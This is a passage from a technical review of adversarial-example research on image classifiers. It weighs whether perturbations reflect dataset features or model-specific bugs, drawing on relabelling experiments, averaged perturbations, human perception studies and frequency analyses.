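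On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues also measured how often the network trained on fixed targets labeled an ordinary image as the next class, which it would do if it had learned from the visible objects in its training images. It chose the next class for 16.2% of the test images and the true class for 43.7%. On CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later, the network trained on random targets scored 55% and the one trained on fixed targets scored 44%, so the result does not depend on the original test images.

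### Faint traces of visible features

In the random-target set, a robust feature can still become slightly correlated with the labels. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which an attacker can change by only 0.1. The feature is robust because the attacker cannot reverse its sign. If the label "cat" counts as 1 and "dog" as −1, the product of feature and label averages zero when the labels are random. The attack raises the feature by 0.1 on every image given the label "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 on every image given the label "dog", so the average rises to 0.1. A network can learn from this small correlation that high values mean "cat", which is also true of ordinary photographs.

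Fixed targets remove the loophole, because all cats now have the label "dog" and the attack lowers their feature value only from 1 to 0.9. The product of label and feature value averages −0.9, so a network that uses the feature learns to classify cats as dogs.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much of the result this could explain. He trained a linear model on the relabelled sets, using only the ten features of a robust linear classifier as input. The model classified 23.5% of ordinary test images correctly after training on random targets, and 6.81%, which is below chance, after training on fixed targets. The 23.5% is a lower bound because nonlinear robust features could leak too.

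A control by Ilyas and colleagues gave a similar figure without restricting the new network to linear features. They built both sets by attacking an adversarially trained network, whose perturbations should contain few non-robust features. New networks reached 25.2% accuracy with random targets. With fixed targets they reached 5.8% and chose the class after the correct one on 65.5% of the images. By both estimates, leakage accounts for roughly a quarter of the improvement over guessing on the random-target set. It can't account for the 43.7% on the fixed-target set, because there it pushes the network towards the wrong class.

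### Perturbations without class information

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that fool a network without containing anything another network can use. He trained a ResNet-18 $f$ to attack and ten more, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, from other seeds. Instead of only lowering the attacked network's loss on the target class, his attack minimises

$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y).$$

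The second term keeps the other ten networks at the correct label $y$. The attack therefore has to avoid any change that would move all the networks towards the target, such as a blue tint that makes a dog look slightly more like an airplane.

Nakkiran then used these perturbations to build a fixed-target set. The results below are for an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
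|---|---|---|
| Attacked network gives the target class | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Newly trained network also gives the target class | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Network trained on the fixed-target set gives the true class | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Network trained on the fixed-target set gives the next class | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The two attacks fool the original network almost equally often, but a new network learns the true classes only from ordinary PGD. Even with ordinary PGD, Nakkiran's network predicted the next class more often than the true one, the opposite of what Ilyas and colleagues found. He used a smaller network, a different norm and only ten attack steps. Such choices evidently affect how strongly a network relies on the faint signals rather than the visible animals.

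Crawford and colleagues repeated this experiment too and got 11.3% accuracy with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones. The 11.3% is the stronger evidence that the perturbations contain no usable class information. With fixed targets, the visible animals predict every label, so a network might overlook a weak signal in the perturbations. With random targets, the network had no better clue than the perturbations, yet it did hardly better than guessing.

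Nakkiran also made an artificial dataset to show that a network can be fragile even when the class signal is robust. Its images are all black or all white, with a little random noise on every pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can separate the two classes and withstand an L-infinity perturbation of 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. A ResNet-18 that fitted 10,000 of these images almost perfectly changed its answer on nearly every test image after a perturbation of 0.01. The network was still robust after one epoch and became fragile as it fitted the wrong labels, much as Tanay and Griffin's support vector machine did on its corrupted images.

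In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accepted that bugs exist, and that perhaps only certain architectures can learn the useful features that cause adversarial examples. But they argued that removing the bugs would not remove the vulnerability, because useful but fragile features would remain.

### How often ordinary attacks use bugs

Nakkiran's attack deliberately avoids shared features, so its results don't reveal how many ordinary perturbations are bugs. Crawford and colleagues estimated this for networks trained on CIFAR-10. For each network they attacked, they trained four more from other seeds and averaged the four networks' output probabilities. They then compared this average, $\tilde f$, on an image before and after the attack:

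$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x)\,\|\,\tilde f(x+\delta)\big)}{\rho_{y,t}}.$$

$JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and largest when no class has a probability above zero in both. The denominator $\rho_{y,t}$ is the average distance between the outputs for an ordinary image of class $y$ and an ordinary image of class $t$. A score near 1 means that the perturbation changes the four networks' output about as much as replacing an image of a frog with one of a truck would. A score near 0 means that the perturbation barely affects any network except the attacked one, and Crawford and colleagues call such a perturbation an adversarial bug.

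They ran 100 steps of targeted PGD against three versions of ResNet-50 and kept only the successful perturbations. The table gives the share that scored below 0.10. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

| L-infinity budget | Ordinary training | SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | |
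| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | | | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | | | 3.5% |

At 1/255, the ordinary network still classified 66.5% of the attacked images correctly, and most of the successful attacks were bugs. At 8/255, almost every attack succeeded and almost none was a bug. Crawford and colleagues conclude that bugs often need a smaller perturbation than features do, and that gradient attacks favour features once the budget is large enough.

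Part of this trend may come from the score itself. Suppose a perturbation lowers the other networks' log-odds for the correct class over the target by 1 for every 1/255 of budget, and the log-odds start at 6. At 1/255, the probability of the correct class falls only from 99.8% to 99.3%, and the score is about 0.03. At 8/255, the probability falls to 12% and the score is about 0.85. The direction and the shared component it contains are the same in both cases. A low score at a small budget therefore means the shared component was too weak to matter to the other networks, but it could still be present.

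Crawford and colleagues' comparison avoids this problem by using a single budget, 16/255. They applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to perturbed images. Ordinary PGD images kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Images from Nakkiran's attack kept it 3.9% of the time and went back to the true label 85.7% of the time. The two kinds of perturbation therefore differ in more than their effect on other networks, although Crawford and colleagues expect most real perturbations to lie between these extremes.

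The SAM results show that the learning rule affects the model-specific component. On the same images, SAM cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average L2 perturbation needed to change the shared features was 0.38 with or without SAM, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. Perturbations for a SAM-trained network should be easier to predict without training the network, because less of its vulnerability depends on the seed.

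### Learning without labels

The new networks described so far all learned from labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests three methods that learn from images alone. Contrastive learning trains a network to represent altered copies of the same image similarly, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion training trains it to remove added noise. The paper then trains a linear classifier on each network's internal representation to measure how much class information the representation contains.

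Li and colleagues used a different kind of set from the 2019 paper, not the relabelled PGD images. Each image in it starts as a randomly chosen photograph, which an optimiser changes until the last hidden layer of an ordinary network responds to it as it does to a training image $x$. The result gets the label of $x$, though it mostly still looks like the original photograph. Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on such a set with labels, and it reached 87.7% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

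To compare the methods fairly, Li and colleagues divided each method's accuracy on the altered images by its accuracy on ordinary photographs. The lowest ratio among the four methods, which included ordinary training with labels, was 0.307. For a similar set of images built from a robust network, the lowest ratio was 0.791. Features extracted from the label-free networks did not carry over to other methods either. Attacks transferred across three architectures trained with labels, but transferred poorly between learning methods, even when both networks were ResNet-50s. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a learning method rather than truly useful features of the images.

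That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. In the two-component example of coarse and fine detail, the fine component is the better guide to the class, but it varies twenty times less than the coarse one. A network that learns to reconstruct images can ignore it with almost no increase in error. So one would expect poor results without labels even if the signal is real but faint. The experiment does count against a derivation that works for every network trained on the same images. A pattern computed from images and labels may apply only to networks that learned from those labels.

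Li and colleagues also questioned whether the set built from a robust network contains only robust features, because networks trained on it in the ordinary way were only slightly robust to AutoAttack, a strong standard combination of attacks. Crawford and colleagues found the same weakness, with 2.0% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Only 9.6% of the successful perturbations scored below 0.10, so bugs were not the main cause. The images they extracted from the network trained on the robust set looked much more like those from an ordinary network than like the robust images it had trained on. The new network had found fragile features in images meant to exclude them. Crawford and colleagues infer that a dataset's features depend partly on how a network processes the images.

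### One perturbation for many images

Deriving one pattern per class from the dataset alone would produce universal perturbations, so it matters how much class information such perturbations contain. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, repeated the random-target experiment with universal perturbations. They computed one perturbation for each batch of images and kept only the images that it caused the model to classify as the target class. They reduced the comparison set of ordinary perturbations by the same amount.

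| Images and budget | Ordinary perturbations | Universal perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-M10, L2 budget 6 | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| ImageNet-M10, L-infinity budget 8/255 | 78.7% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 budget 1 | 64.3% | 23.3% |

ImageNet-M10 consists of ten balanced groups of ImageNet classes, so random guessing gives 10% accuracy. The scores for universal perturbations are low enough that leakage could explain much of them. To check, Park and colleagues built a fixed-target version with universal perturbations at the L-infinity budget. New networks still reached up to 19.1%, so at least some of the signal was non-robust.

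They also varied the number of images that share a perturbation. Accuracy was 74.5% with one image per perturbation, 57.1% with two, 34.3% with 16 and 19.1% with 256. Dividing the budget among more images does not explain the decline, because perturbations for single images with half the budget gave 76.6%. Restricting the images that share a perturbation to a single class raised accuracy only from 23.2% to 23.9%.

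For a linear classifier, one pattern would contain all the class information. The gap in these experiments suggests that most of the class information in perturbations of real networks depends on the image. A derivation of this part would have to work image by image, as the kernel attack of Tsilivis and Kempe does.

The gap may exaggerate the difference, however, because a network can fit a universal set by memorising a few repeated patterns, without learning to recognise the same signals in ordinary photographs. Park and colleagues found that using a larger number of distinct universal perturbations raised accuracy only marginally. But perturbations for the same class came out very similar each time, so adding more may not have provided much variety.

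### The first network's part in the result

Each of these training sets depends on a network that had already learned the classes from correct labels. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the new network learns from the first network's errors and so recovers part of what that network had learned. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two epochs, to 63.1% accuracy, used it to label all the training images, and deleted every image it labelled correctly. A new network trained on the remaining 18,768 unperturbed images, with their wrong labels, classified 49.7% of the test images correctly.

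Wallace found that this also works with pictures from another task. A network trained on handwritten digits labelled each picture in Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, with a digit, so a dress might be labelled 8. A new network trained only on these labelled clothing pictures then recognised 91% of real digits.

Researchers call this kind of copying distillation. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the new network cannot be copying weights, since the relabelled sets also work for other architectures, so it can only be learning the same features, as they had claimed. For example, a network that mislabels a horse on a green background as a frog passes on the useful association between green and frogs. They added that the labels on Nakkiran's images also match the first network's answers, yet networks trained on those images do not learn the true classes. Matching the first network's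 answers is therefore not enough, and the perturbations must contain signals that work on new photographs.

The reply is convincing on that point, and the theorem of Kumano and colleagues describes one way this can happen, with perturbations that are weighted sums of training images. But the reply does not account for the first network's role. The labelled photographs contain many features that predict the class, and the first network's training determines which of them its perturbations change and by how much. The experiment proves that class information reached the perturbations, but it does not provide a way to calculate them before the first network has been trained.

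Success in the experiment also would not show that a derived pattern is the right one. Suppose someone skips the first network and adds a faint copy of the average frog image to every image with the random label "frog", and does the same for the other classes. A new network could learn the typical colours of each class from these copies and do better than chance on ordinary photographs. The average frog image would then pass the test, although it may look nothing like the perturbation that PGD finds.

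## Whether the patterns look like the classes they imitate

New networks can learn classes from perturbations that look like noise to a person, so a perturbation can contain class information without resembling anything. Some researchers still report recognisable objects in perturbations, usually after combining many into one picture. Combining them also changes how the patterns look, so some of the resemblance may come from the method.

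### Averaging over 270 networks

Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, assumed that each network's perturbation contains recognisable structure hidden by noise, and that the noise differs between networks. They took 200 photographs from 20 ImageNet classes and attacked 270 networks with diverse architectures. For each network they used ten copies of the photograph with a little random noise $\xi$ added, then averaged all 2,700 perturbations:

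$$V(x) = \frac{1}{2700}\sum_{i=1}^{270}\sum_{j=1}^{10} V_i(x+\xi_{ij}).$$

Here $V_i$ is the perturbation for network $i$. They repeated this with three gradient attacks. BIM applies FGSM in many small steps, CW searches for a small perturbation that reliably succeeds, and DeepFool steps towards the nearest estimated decision boundary. A 2023 follow-up, *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, added two attacks that use no gradients.

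After averaging, the untargeted perturbations looked like the photographed object with light and dark reversed. The perturbation for a shark photograph showed the shark's outline. Menn and colleagues call this masking, because adding the perturbation reduces the contrast of the object's features. To measure how recognisable the shapes were, they reversed the sign of the averaged BIM perturbations, rescaled them for display and asked people which of the 20 classes each one came from. Twelve people judged each group of 50 perturbations. After they removed the highest and lowest scores in each group, average accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 5% for guessing.

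Networks that had not contributed to the averages did the same task. The table shows the share of perturbations from which they correctly identified the class of the original photograph.

| | BIM | CW | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, one network | 5.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| ImageNet, averaged | 56.0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| CIFAR-10, one network | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, averaged | 63% | 46% | 21% |
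| MNIST, one network | 18% | 46% | 17% |
| MNIST, averaged | 57% | 44% | 68% |

The MNIST rows come closest to a test of how the starting weights affect the patterns, because all 100 source networks had the same architecture and differed only in those weights. Averaging across networks made the BIM and DeepFool perturbations much easier to recognise. The CW perturbations were already recognisable from a single network, so the starting weights do not always hide the structure.

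The averaged perturbations were also strong attacks. Menn and colleagues kept only the sign of each value and set its size to 0.02 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. Four test networks classified 81.8% of the original photographs correctly, and 82.0% after random changes of the same size. The averaged BIM perturbations cut accuracy to 13.2%. Perturbations made on a single ResNet-50 cut the accuracy of the other three networks only to 63.3%.

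The 2023 paper then used hand-drawn object outlines to split each averaged perturbation into the part on the object and the part on the background. The object part alone lowered accuracy to 32.2–37.0%, depending on the attack. The background part lowered it only to 60.6–69.0%, although it covered more of the image. The paper treats the object part as the recognisable part, but that part includes any noise inside the outline as well as the shape. A noise-like perturbation on the object might also lower accuracy more than one on the background, so the experiment shows that attacks work best on the object, but not whether the visible shape is the reason.

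### A reversed shark is not a shark pattern

Masking is weak evidence for class-specific patterns, because the recognisable object comes from the photograph under attack. A linear classifier has one pattern per pair of classes, so it cannot produce a new outline for each photograph of a shark. The masking results agree better with a formula that takes the image as an input, such as the gradient for two Gaussian classes with unequal covariances, which can weaken whatever texture the photograph already has. A useful control would compute the reversed outline directly from the photograph, without any network, and add it at the same perturbation size. If it fooled networks about as often, masking would not need any information about classes.

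Class features are easier to see in targeted attacks. An averaged perturbation that pushed a Siamese cat towards "tiger" turned its fur orange, strengthened its stripes and changed its eyes from blue to orange. A hen pushed towards "cock" gained a larger, redder crest. Menn and colleagues call this generation. They chose pairs of similar classes for these examples and report that the method struggles with dissimilar ones, such as turning a cat into a car. They argue that there are many ways to make that change, so different networks add different features, which cancel in the average.

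Cancellation rules out a single recognisable car pattern that appears in the same position in every network's perturbations. The networks could still have something in common, because if two of them add wheels in different places, averaging over networks blurs the wheels out.

Menn and colleagues found the outlines in the averaged perturbations for CIFAR-10 cats hard to identify, yet the test networks still classified these perturbations as cats. To find out why, they gave four networks 100 images of random noise. DenseNet-40 classified all of them as cats. PyramidNet-110 classified 95% as cats and DIA-ResNet-164 77%, and both classified the rest as birds. ResNet-56 classified all of them as birds. Menn and colleagues suggest that cats and birds appear in so many shapes and postures that a network learns to use these labels for anything it can't identify.

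If so, we can't infer what a cat perturbation contains from the fact that a network "recognises" it. A class that a network uses as a default may also have no visual pattern of its own, even though the dataset is the reason the network defaults to it.

### What averaging adds

Clipping can produce masking even without a network. Most attacks keep perturbed pixel values between 0 and 1, so a white pixel can only become darker and a black one only lighter. If an attacker adds random changes of $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ and clips the result, the average change at a white pixel is $-\varepsilon/2$, while the average of 2,700 such changes at a mid-grey pixel is typically only about $\varepsilon/52$. The bright and dark parts of the photograph would therefore appear in reverse, about 26 times stronger than the remaining noise. Menn and colleagues avoided this by not clipping. They demonstrated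 the effect with a photograph of a lemon, where the clipped perturbation matched the fruit's colours and outline more closely than the unclipped one.

The noisy copies are a subtler problem. For a single gradient step, averaging over copies gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[\nabla_x f(x+\xi)\big] = \nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[f(x+\xi)\big],$$

which is the gradient of a smoothed version of the network. Smoothing a network is one way to make it more robust, and it makes its gradients look more like images. The 2023 paper repeated the ImageNet experiments without noise. The outlines were fainter but still visible, and the object part of the perturbation still attacked much better than the background. So smoothing is not the main cause, although it makes the pictures clearer.

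When Menn and colleagues averaged over very many noisy copies but used only one network, they saw faint checkerboards. Increasing the noise made the checkerboards clearer and changed their spacing. They suspect that the pattern is linked to known artefacts of convolutional networks. They also saw unexplained halos around objects. Averaging can therefore reveal traces of the architecture as well as of the data.

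Averaging perturbations over many networks mainly preserves what the networks share. In the CIFAR-10 networks of He and colleagues, the shared part made up only about 8% of a perturbation's squared length. If the same were true of Menn and colleagues' networks, the shared part would make up about 96% of the squared length of an average over 270 networks. The average can therefore show a clear outline even if each perturbation is mostly specific to one model.

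### One perturbation for many images

Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, in *Attack to Explain Deep Representation* (2020), combined perturbations over images instead of networks. They looked for a single perturbation that makes one ordinary network assign a chosen label to 256 random ImageNet photographs from other classes. They built it step by step in the direction that raised the target's probability, keeping its L2 norm within 10, until the average probability reached 0.8. They then refined it by passing it through the network's convolutional layers, keeping only the regions that caused strong activity and multiplying those by 5. They continued the attack from there, repeating the refinement every 50 steps.

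The patterns for VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-V2 contained clear shapes that people can connect with the target class. No photographs of the target class were used, so the shapes must come from the networks' weights. This is good evidence that an ordinary network's gradients contain visible class structure, which many researchers had seen only in adversarially trained networks.

This result is weaker evidence about ordinary perturbations, because several steps of the procedure favour visible shapes. The refinement removes the diffuse parts of the pattern, and Jalwana and colleagues chose the 0.8 threshold because it made the shapes clear. The procedure also produced different pictures of the same class from different starting photographs, so there is no single pattern per class that a formula could be expected to match.

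In *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues, 2021), the same researchers computed a single perturbation to make a network classify images of one whole class as another, such as ostriches as zebras. With an L-infinity budget of 15 on the 0–255 scale, it worked on average on 71% to 86% of new images of the source class, depending on the network. They then removed the budget and continued until the label of every test image changed. Salient features of the target class appeared repeatedly across the resulting perturbation, even without the refinement step.

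Removing the budget does not necessarily make a perturbation enormous. For MobileNet-V2, perturbations that worked on 95% of the training images had L2 lengths of about 3,600 to 7,400, or typical changes of 9 to 19 per pixel value, compared with an L2 budget of 4,500 in the ordinary attack. If the perturbations shown for VGG-16 were of similar length, size alone is unlikely to explain the shapes. Requiring one perturbation to work on every image of a class probably matters more, since this cancels whatever depends on a single photograph.

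Akhtar and colleagues also found that the target's features became more pronounced when the two classes looked less alike. Menn and colleagues found the opposite when they averaged over networks. Both results would follow if each network had its own visible version of the target class and these versions did not line up pixel by pixel.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, used a network's class scores to measure how much a perturbation resembles a class. They gave VGG-19 a photograph, a perturbation and the sum of the two, and compared the three lists of 1,000 class scores. They also added two ordinary photographs. The scores of that sum had a correlation of 0.88 with those of one photograph and 0.19 with those of the other, so the first dominated.

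When a universal perturbation towards "sea lion" was added to a photograph, the network's class scores for the perturbed photograph followed those for the perturbation alone, and their correlation with the original photograph's scores was close to zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that universal perturbations are features and that images act like noise added to them. The result was reversed for a PGD perturbation made for a single image. Its own scores were only weakly related to those of the perturbed image, and it changed the label only in combination with that image. A network can therefore detect a class in a universal perturbation alone, but usually not in a perturbation made for a single image.

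If images are only background noise, the choice of images should hardly matter. Zhang and colleagues computed universal perturbations from photographs of everyday scenes and places, and these worked almost as well as perturbations computed from ImageNet. White images and random noise worked less well, so some property of photographs still makes them better backgrounds.

People who look closely can see sea-lion-like shapes in these perturbations for each of the networks tested, but other networks mostly do not respond to them. The perturbation made on VGG-16 caused that network to classify 82.9% of images as sea lions. The figure was 13.7% for VGG-19, a close relative, and at most 0.03% for AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. Visible resemblance to a class is therefore a poor guide to whether other networks will respond to the pattern.

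### Why adversarially trained networks have class-like gradients

The gradients of adversarially trained networks are recognisable without averaging or a perturbation budget. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) give a geometric explanation in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* Photographs lie close to a surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. A small step along the surface leads to another plausible photograph, while a step away from it leads to an image that could not be a photograph. They split the input gradient of a class output $f$ into a part along the surface and a part away from it.

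For a small random change $u$, the output changes by about $\nabla_x f^\top u$. If $u_{\text{off}}$ is the part of $u$ that leads away from the surface, then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]} \approx \frac{\|\nabla_x^{\text{off}} f\|^2}{\|\nabla_x f\|^2}.$$

The left side measures how sensitive the network is to changes that leave the surface, and the right side measures how much of the gradient points off the surface. A network that is insensitive to such changes must therefore have a gradient that lies along the surface, and such a gradient can look like part of a photograph.

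Robust training does not single out these directions, so Srinivas and colleagues also had to explain why it favours them. Their argument uses a simple form of robust training that penalises the length of the gradient:

$$L + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x^{\text{on}} f\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x^{\text{off}} f\|^2.$$

Shrinking the part along the surface makes the classes harder to tell apart and raises the loss $L$. Shrinking the other part doesn't raise $L$, because no training image lies in those directions, so training removes that part first. For the same reason, a weight penalty erases the leftover random weights that Melamed and colleagues describe.

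Srinivas and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with several robust methods, using an autoencoder to estimate the surface. As they strengthened the robust training, sensitivity to changes away from the surface fell, while sensitivity along it stayed roughly constant. Under still stronger training, both fell and accuracy dropped steeply. The gradients looked most like images at intermediate training strengths. The researchers call networks in that range Bayes-aligned, after the Bayes-optimal classifier, the most accurate one possible. They acknowledge having no rigorous proof that robust training produces such networks.

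To measure how image-like a gradient was, they compared it with $\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y)$, the direction in which an image becomes more probable as a member of its class. They estimated this direction with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The direction depends on the images and labels, not on the classifier, so for robust networks it may be possible to get something close to the class-like gradient without training the classifier, though this still requires training a generator.

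The comparison has two weaknesses. The gradient of the best classifier is a difference,

$$\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) - \sum_k p(k \mid x)\,\nabla_x \log p(x \mid k),$$

and Srinivas and colleagues used only the first term as a stand-in. That term also contains structure common to all photographs, which can make a gradient look image-like without distinguishing one class from another.

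The second weakness is that the diffusion model describes images with added noise, at a level of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. In the two-component example of coarse and fine detail, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 would change the best weights from (1, 40) to about (1, 0.5) and reduce their angle to the class-mean difference from 83 to about 21 degrees. The noise removes the fine detail that makes the most accurate classifier fragile, so the comparison favours smooth gradients. Without the noise, the best classifier for the example has a noise-like pattern, contrary to the hypothesis of Srinivas and colleagues that the gradients of Bayes-optimal classifiers look meaningful to people.

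### People lean the same way, slightly

A person might respond to class structure in a perturbation without being able to name it. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people perturbed photographs for about 63 milliseconds each and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. They made each perturbation using ten networks at once, some with an extra layer that blurs the image as the human eye does. The L-infinity budget was 32 on the 0–255 scale, which is large enough to notice.

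People made more errors on these images than on controls with the same perturbation turned upside down. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reported an increase of 4 to 9 percentage points for an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants, in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. Elsayed and colleagues also showed participants images for which neither answer was right, such as an airplane perturbed towards "dog", and people chose the target class more often than chance. Poorer image quality would not explain that preference.

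Veerabadran and colleagues later used budgets of 2 to 16 and gave people unlimited time. They showed two versions of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. In three experiments with nearly 400 people each, people chose the version that the networks favoured about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. In one experiment the two versions were perturbed towards different classes, and people's choices depended on which class the researchers asked about. At a budget of 2, people's choices in this experiment matched the perturbation on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that had not been used to make the perturbations.

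The effect is reliable but small, and attacking several networks at once may have enlarged it, because this favours what the networks share, as averaging does. When Elsayed and colleagues attacked fewer networks, a cat perturbed towards "dog" looked much less like a dog, though they showed this with only one photograph.

*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) reanalysed *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, in which people guessed the labels that networks had given to strange synthetic images. About 90% of participants did better than chance, but average agreement with the network was only 10%, compared with 2% for guessing among the 48 labels. In a new experiment with four options, agreement was 49.8% when the wrong options were random and 28.5% when they shared obvious features with the image, such as a glowing orange curve. Veerabadran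 and colleagues compared pairs such as cat and truck, or elephant and clock, so their participants may have responded to fur-like texture or straight edges rather than to anything specific to cats.

Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the shared bias to higher-order statistics of natural images, which both people and networks pick up. Their main evidence is that perturbations made on two very different architectures biased people. They did not compute any such statistic or use one to predict people's choices. People also strongly preferred perturbations made on a self-attention network to those made on a convolutional one. The self-attention network's perturbations followed edges more closely, so the architecture affects how visible the class structure is.

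### Resemblance and origin

A pattern can come entirely from dataset statistics and still not look like anything recognizable. This can happen with the weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ when two Gaussian classes differ in fine detail. The lack of cat outlines in CIFAR-10 perturbations may be a real example, if networks label images "cat" when they match no other class.

Resemblance to a class also doesn't show that a pattern can be derived from the dataset alone. A reversed shark comes from the photograph under attack, and a sea lion in a universal perturbation comes from one network's weights. The network learned about sea lions from its training images, so the shape is evidence that the dataset influenced the pattern. But the shape doesn't show which statistic of the images determined it, and the sea-lion patterns fail almost completely on unrelated networks, which implies that architecture or training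 determined much of the rest. Changing the training images while keeping everything else fixed would test the dataset's contribution more directly.

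## Whether the patterns change when the dataset changes

A researcher can test how much of a pattern comes from the dataset by altering the training images, retraining the network with nothing else changed, and attacking it again. The data determine any part of the pattern that changes as expected from the alteration. If the pattern stays the same, it comes from the architecture, the learning rule or the seed.

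Swapping CIFAR-10 for ImageNet is less informative than making a targeted change to one dataset, because the swap changes the image size, the number of classes and usually the training schedule all at once. Deleting or moving a band of spatial frequencies changes one known property, and planting a feature gives the researcher something known to look for in the perturbations. In the synthetic data of Stevinson and colleagues, the correlations between features determined whether attacks transferred between models trained from different random seeds, but these correlations are harder to control in photographs.

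### Swapping CIFAR-10 for ImageNet

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, argue that the frequencies of adversarial perturbations depend on the dataset and are not inherently high or low. They trained separate ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller images. After attacking the validation images with PGD, they computed the gradient of the highest class score with respect to the perturbed image. They then applied the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which writes an image as a sum of cosine waves from coarse to fine, and sorted the result into 64 frequencies.

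For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the gradient tended towards high frequencies, and adversarial training moved it towards low ones. For TinyImageNet and ImageNet, the gradient was already in the low and middle frequencies before adversarial training. Similarly, when attacks were confined to one frequency at a time, high frequencies did the most damage only to the ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

Maiya and colleagues also trained networks on images with part of the spectrum deleted. Removing 90% of the lowest quarter of the frequencies reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Removing most of the highest quarter made almost no difference except on CIFAR-10. The perturbations therefore lie roughly in the frequencies the networks use for classification, as the feature view predicts.

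The trend also appeared with VGG-16, with L2 attacks and after shrinking the larger images. But the training schedules differed, with 350 epochs for CIFAR-10 and 100 for TinyImageNet, and the ordinary ImageNet networks were pretrained. The published gradient images also use histogram equalisation, which exaggerates small differences, so they are a better guide to which frequencies dominate than to how strongly they dominate. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports a similar contrast for the perturbations themselves, with an ordinary ImageNet transformer relying less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart.

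Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, compared CIFAR-10 with SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos of the same size. They penalised networks for scoring an image differently from a copy without fine detail. Against PGD with an L-infinity budget of 0.03, these networks reached up to 41% accuracy on SVHN but showed no robustness on CIFAR-10. They attribute the difference to class information lying mostly in low frequencies in SVHN but across the spectrum in CIFAR-10. However, they used a different architecture for each dataset, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the dataset.

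### A trend that looks the same on every dataset

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, seem to contradict Maiya and colleagues. They found the same trend on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, for four architectures and both FGSM and PGD. They used wavelets (short, localised waves) to split each image into eight frequency bands, then computed the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed images in each band. A low similarity means the perturbation changed that band a lot.

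The abstract describes the two bands with the lowest similarities as the high-frequency parts of low-frequency bands, but the conclusion describes them as the low-frequency parts of high-frequency bands. More simply, average similarity falls as frequency rises. Wavelet splitting keeps only every second sample after each filter, which reverses the order of frequencies within the upper half, so the "low" part of the high band contains the finest detail. From lowest to highest true frequency, the eight bands have average similarities of 0.9996, 0.971, 0.939, 0.899, 0.851, 0.770, 0.692 and 0.647.

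This steady fall says more about photographs than about perturbations. If a perturbation is unrelated to the image within a band and is $r$ times as long as the image's content there, the similarity is

$$\cos = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}.$$

The perturbation's length is then about 3% of that of the image's content in the coarsest frequency band and about 120% in the finest. Photographs contain far less fine detail than coarse structure, so a perturbation equally strong at every frequency would make similarity fall from coarse to fine bands on any set of photographs. The datasets could therefore share this trend even if the frequencies of their perturbations differ.

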